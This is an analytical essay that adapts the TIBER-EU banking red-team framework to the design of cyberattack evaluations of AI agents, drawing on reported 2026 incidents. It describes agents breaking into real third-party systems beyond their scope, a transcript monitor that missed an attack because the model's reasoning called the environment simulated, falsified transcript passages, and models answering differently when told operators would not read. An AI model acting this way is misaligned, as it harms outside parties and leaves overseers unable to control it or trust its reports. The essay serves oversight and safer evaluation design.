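TIBER-EU has several safeguards against testers doing things they shouldn't, and the incidents show which of these an AI evaluator could rely on. One safeguard is the scope, which all sides agree on in the test plan. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents named the systems in scope. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the AI Security Institute had not explicitly told its agents what they must not do on the internet.

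Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and a source told Sabin that the labs and Irregular were not fully aligned on procedures and safeguards. A single plan that both sides had to approve might have exposed the misunderstanding. The plan could also list every fictional company, so that somebody could check whether any shared a name with a real one.

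A written scope restrains an AI agent less than it restrains a human tester, who can remember it for months and could lose a career by ignoring it. Anthropic replayed parts of Mythos 5's run and inserted a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

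The network itself therefore has to block everything outside the scope. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside evaluators to verify the isolation before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to escape beforehand, under close human supervision, because a correct configuration may still contain an unknown flaw. Evaluators should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than tell the model it has no internet access, which may turn out to be false.

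TIBER-EU testers hand over a list of identifying details in advance. In an AI test, such a list would mainly help outsiders. The first two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusion, and they could have used the list to search their logs for it. But an agent may create new accounts and files during the run, as Mythos 5 did, so the evaluator would have to keep adding to the list.

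Each run also needs its own identifiers, because investigators would otherwise struggle to tell which run had left which traces. Opus 4.7 found user accounts on the real company's system that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left.

The head of a TIBER-EU control team can halt a test, but this power is useful only if someone is watching. Anthropic's runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and no human stopped them. One model ended its attack when it identified the target as real. Another lost access, a third ran out of time, and the fourth used up its token budget, the amount of text it was allowed to process. The earliest incident happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, told Osmonbekov that she was surprised by how long the developers took to notice, and said that they had not monitored the tests in real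 time.

The AI Security Institute began an investigation within an hour of discovering the activity, ended the tests and quarantined the environments. The agents had been active for about three days by then, so the delay was mostly in discovering the activity rather than in responding to it.

Human testers can call the control team if something is wrong, and an agent needs a way to do the same. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but the command didn't work. During the run, it tried to give up seven more times and also broke into a third party's machine. An evaluator should test the abort command before the first run and make sure it alerts a human.

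Anthropic now has a monitor that blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts someone. A separate monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It marked only about 1 per cent of the model's actions as suspicious, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the share rose to about 50 per cent.

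In the incident that ended when the model stopped by itself, the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model had not written in its reasoning about the harm it was causing. An evaluator would do well to use two monitors, one that reads the reasoning and one that sees only the actions.

### An independent control team

A bank's control team works for the bank, which owns the systems and bears the risk. In an AI assessment, an escape would put people outside the developer at risk, and the developer has an interest in the result. The control team should therefore be independent of both the developer and the defenders.

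Most of the control team's tasks are the same as in tests of financial firms. It approves the plan, keeps the schedule secret, grants help and can halt the test. But it also has to be on duty whenever an agent is running, including at night, because an agent can do a lot between weekly meetings.

AI assessments usually have no equivalent of the test manager. A government body such as the AI Security Institute could take this role when a developer hires a private evaluator. Anthropic has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to investigate its incidents for at least eight weeks. This is a similar outside check, but it takes place after the incidents have happened.

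### Defenders who don't know when to expect an attack

A bank's blue team doesn't know about the test, but analysts hired to watch a simulated network will, so the evaluator can hide only the timing. Runs could start at random, separated by days without an intrusion. On those days, software would imitate employees at work and occasionally do something odd but harmless. The evaluator could then count false alarms, which the reports on bank tests leave out.

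The defenders would still be unusually alert. A blue team that faces a 12-week attack every three years, the interval the ECB treats as the norm, is under attack about 8 per cent of the time. To make attacks equally rare, an evaluator would have to spread ten one-day runs over about 130 working days, or six months, and few developers would delay releasing a model for that long.

A security company that monitors many clients' networks could offer more realistic conditions. If its managers agreed, they could present the simulated network to their analysts as one more client to monitor during their ordinary work. The control team would have to intercept any report to the police, as in TIBER-EU, and the company would have to tell the analysts about the test afterwards. Analysts chasing the agent might overlook an attack on a real client.

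### A written profile of the agent

In a financial test, the intruder's profile describes the criminals or spies the testers imitate. In a test of an AI agent, the profile should list the exact version of the model, the software that runs it, the agent's tools, the time and computing power it is allowed, any memory of earlier runs, and which safeguards the evaluator has switched off. The goal, the flags and the permitted methods can stay much as they are in a TIBER-EU plan.

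The ECB has testers disclose each team member's identity, experience and role, and record any change to the team in a revised plan. Giving an agent a new prompt or model version is much like changing the team, so results obtained afterward belong in a separate series. The agent also needs the same freedom to improvise as human testers if the test is to show what it can do, but only inside the closed network.

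The evaluator could run the agent a few times on the same network without defenders, in place of the testers' references. If the agent can't reach the flag even then, the defenders deserve little credit when it fails against them.

The profile also has to state whether the agent is told to avoid being noticed, because a test without that instruction measures how noticeable the agent is by default. Adding the instruction makes the test measure how well the agent can hide when asked, which is closer to what hired testers do.

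Human testers hide from the blue team and report to the control team, but an agent might take such an instruction to mean that it should hide from both. The prompt should tell the agent to hide only from the blue team and to let the control team see every action. It is mildly reassuring that Anthropic found no attempts at concealment in its four incidents.

### Help on fixed terms

A bank's control team decides during the test whether to give the testers a leg-up. An evaluator who wants to compare agents has to set the rules for leg-ups beforehand. For example, software could give the same ordinary employee's account to any agent that has no working login after four hours, so nobody would have to judge how close the agent had come to succeeding. The evaluator would still log each leg-up, as in finance, but could not add a new kind midway, because the earlier runs would not have included it.

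Leg-ups might also make AI tests safer, although the financial authorities don't use them for that purpose. In three of Anthropic's four incidents, the model searched more widely after failing to get what it needed from its intended target. Anthropic now asks evaluators to confirm that every task is solvable, because agents with an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it. A leg-up may make a stalled agent less likely to look for a forbidden way forward, because it provides a permitted one.

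### Two records, kept apart

TIBER-EU testers explain in their plan how they will log their actions and keep the log secure. In a test of an AI agent, the evaluator's software should write the log and store it where the agent can't change it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 7 per cent of the transcripts its investigators evaluated from the OpenAI incident contained falsified passages, and that they had to work with reconstructed timestamps.

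The log should also include every run. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs but missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident. If the evaluator numbers each run before it starts, a missing run will be obvious, and it will be harder to drop runs with unwelcome results.

The defenders should note each alert and decision as it happens and finish this record before they see the agent's log, to avoid the hindsight that can affect a TIBER-EU blue team's report. The evaluator would keep the detection rules the same for the whole series of runs and leave any discussion of causes and fixes until the end, because discussing each run as it finished would train the defenders for the next one.

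### Matching thousands of actions

The Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely contained more than 2,000 actions, too many to treat each one as an attack step. Before the first run, the evaluator should define the steps as milestones, such as the first working login or the first look at customer data. The control team can then give each milestone a detection outcome, as a bank would. Ideally, the people doing the matching would not know which agent they were looking at, and two of them would match the same sample to see how often they disagreed.

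The replay transfers less well to an AI intruder because an agent's explanation of what it was trying to do is weaker evidence than a human tester's. In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had believed the real systems were part of a simulation. In September, it said that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements.

When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 later, the model acknowledged in 13 per cent of its answers that it might be causing real harm. The share rose to 27 per cent when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read.

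An evaluator can return an AI agent to a saved point in the run and change one detail, which is impossible with human testers. Anthropic did this with edited transcripts to find out what would have made its models stop. The same method could show what an agent would have done if the defenders had locked its account an hour earlier.

### Two agents with ten runs each

In a fictional assessment, two agents each attack the same network ten times. If an agent fails to get in by the deadline, it receives an employee's account as a foothold. In runs where the agent succeeds, the defenders either don't act or act too late to protect the flag.

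| Result | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the flag unaided, no response | 1 | 2 |
| Reached the flag unaided, defenders acted | 5 | 0 |
| Reached the flag with the foothold, no response | 0 | 4 |
| Reached the flag with the foothold, defenders acted | 2 | 1 |
| Did not reach the flag | 2 | 3 |
| Total runs | 10 | 10 |

Agent A succeeded without a response in 1 of 10 runs and Agent B in 6 of 10, but four of B's successes came after the evaluator had given it an account. Without help, A succeeded once and B twice. Pooling all the runs therefore makes B look six times as dangerous as A.

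That difference is too small to show that the agents differ. Three successes cannot be divided equally between two agents, so one had to come out ahead. The evaluator would need about 200 runs per agent to have an 80 per cent chance of telling a true rate of 10 per cent from one of 20 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

The pooled result is still some evidence that the agents differ, because if they were equally good, seven successes would split as unevenly as six to one only about 6 per cent of the time. B also seems harder to catch, since the defenders acted in only 1 of the 7 runs in which it reached the flag, compared with 7 of 8 for A. But A reached the flag unaided three times as often. A bank that worries about stolen passwords might reasonably fear B more, but it can't tell from these runs which agent is more likely to break in from outside and remain undisturbed.

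Even the comparison inside the network is imperfect, because agent A received the foothold in 4 runs and agent B in 8, always after a failed start that might have alerted the defenders. A separate series in which both agents begin with the account would be fairer. The AI Security Institute plans to separate the two starting points in its next range.

A short summary can include the important counts. For Agent B, it could report that the agent reached the flag in 2 of 10 runs unaided and in 5 more with an employee's account, and that the defenders acted in 1 of those 7 runs. It should also give the number of steps of the scripted attack that the same defenders had acted on. It should explain why the other three runs failed, because readers otherwise couldn't tell whether the defenders stopped the agent or it got lost.

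The evaluator can omit a pass mark, as TIBER-EU does. A test of an AI intruder has no equivalent of the bank's repair plan, unless the developer decides to add safeguards to the model. Because the network is fictional, the evaluator can publish more than a bank could, but exactly how an agent stayed unnoticed should remain confidential.

### Defenders who learn and defenders who can't be surprised

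Human defenders get better with practice, so it is hard to keep their skill constant across runs. Suppose a team's chance of acting on an intruder rises steadily from 30 per cent in the first run to 60 per cent in the twentieth. If Agent A has the first ten runs and Agent B the last ten, the average chance is 37 per cent against A and 53 per cent against B, and B would look worse at evading the defenders just because it was tested second.

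If the agents take turns, the averages are 44 and 46 per cent, so most of the unfairness disappears. A random order would be nearly as fair on average, and the analysts could not guess which agent's turn it was. The evaluator could also run a second scripted attack of similar difficulty at the end to see how much the team had improved. Even with these measures, the defenders would have more experience than those at a bank that has never faced the agent, so the comparison between agents is more trustworthy than either agent's own score.

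Automated defenders avoid the problem because the evaluator can reset them, but they can't be surprised. An agent that evades them has passed one kind of demanding test, but this doesn't show how it would fare against people, who are less attentive but may notice things the software misses.

The evaluator could limit how many alerts an automated defender may investigate in an hour, to imitate a busy analyst. The limit would be a guess unless it came from the records of a real security operations centre. It might be better to use automated defenders for every run and human defenders for a sample of them. If Agent A is easier to catch than Agent B for both kinds of defender, readers can have more confidence in the ranking.

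### An agent that suspects a test

A model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw a risk that such awareness had weakened the results of alignment testing.

The same worry hardly arises in finance, because the hired testers always know they are in a test, and what matters is that they try their best. An evaluator who wants to know what an agent can do may therefore tell it that it is in an authorised exercise. This also avoids giving the agent false information about its surroundings, which Anthropic thinks contributed to the 2026 incidents.

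But openness may change how the agent attacks. Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents and counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for the newer Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only when they had said, correctly, that the environment was simulated. An agent that takes more risks in a simulation may also be easier to detect there, and the test would then underestimate its stealth.

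Other evidence suggests that a model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less than one might think, at least for Mythos 5. Anthropic added signs that the target was real at one point in the model's transcript. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it continued its attack about as often as before, in roughly 45 per cent of replays. A blunt statement that the machine was on the public internet did stop it from using its original route. However, these experiments concern recklessness, and a model that ignores hints when deciding whether to attack might still respond to them when deciding how quietly to attack.

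The evaluator can at least record whether the agent's reasoning mentions the possibility of a test, and compare the number of alerts in runs where it does and runs where it doesn't. Similar numbers are weak reassurance, because suspicion of a test doesn't always appear in a model's written reasoning.

A more convincing simulation might reduce the suspicion, but the agent would also find it harder to recognise a real system if it reached one by accident. Anthropic already suspects that training in so many simulated environments has biased its models towards assuming they are in one when unsure.
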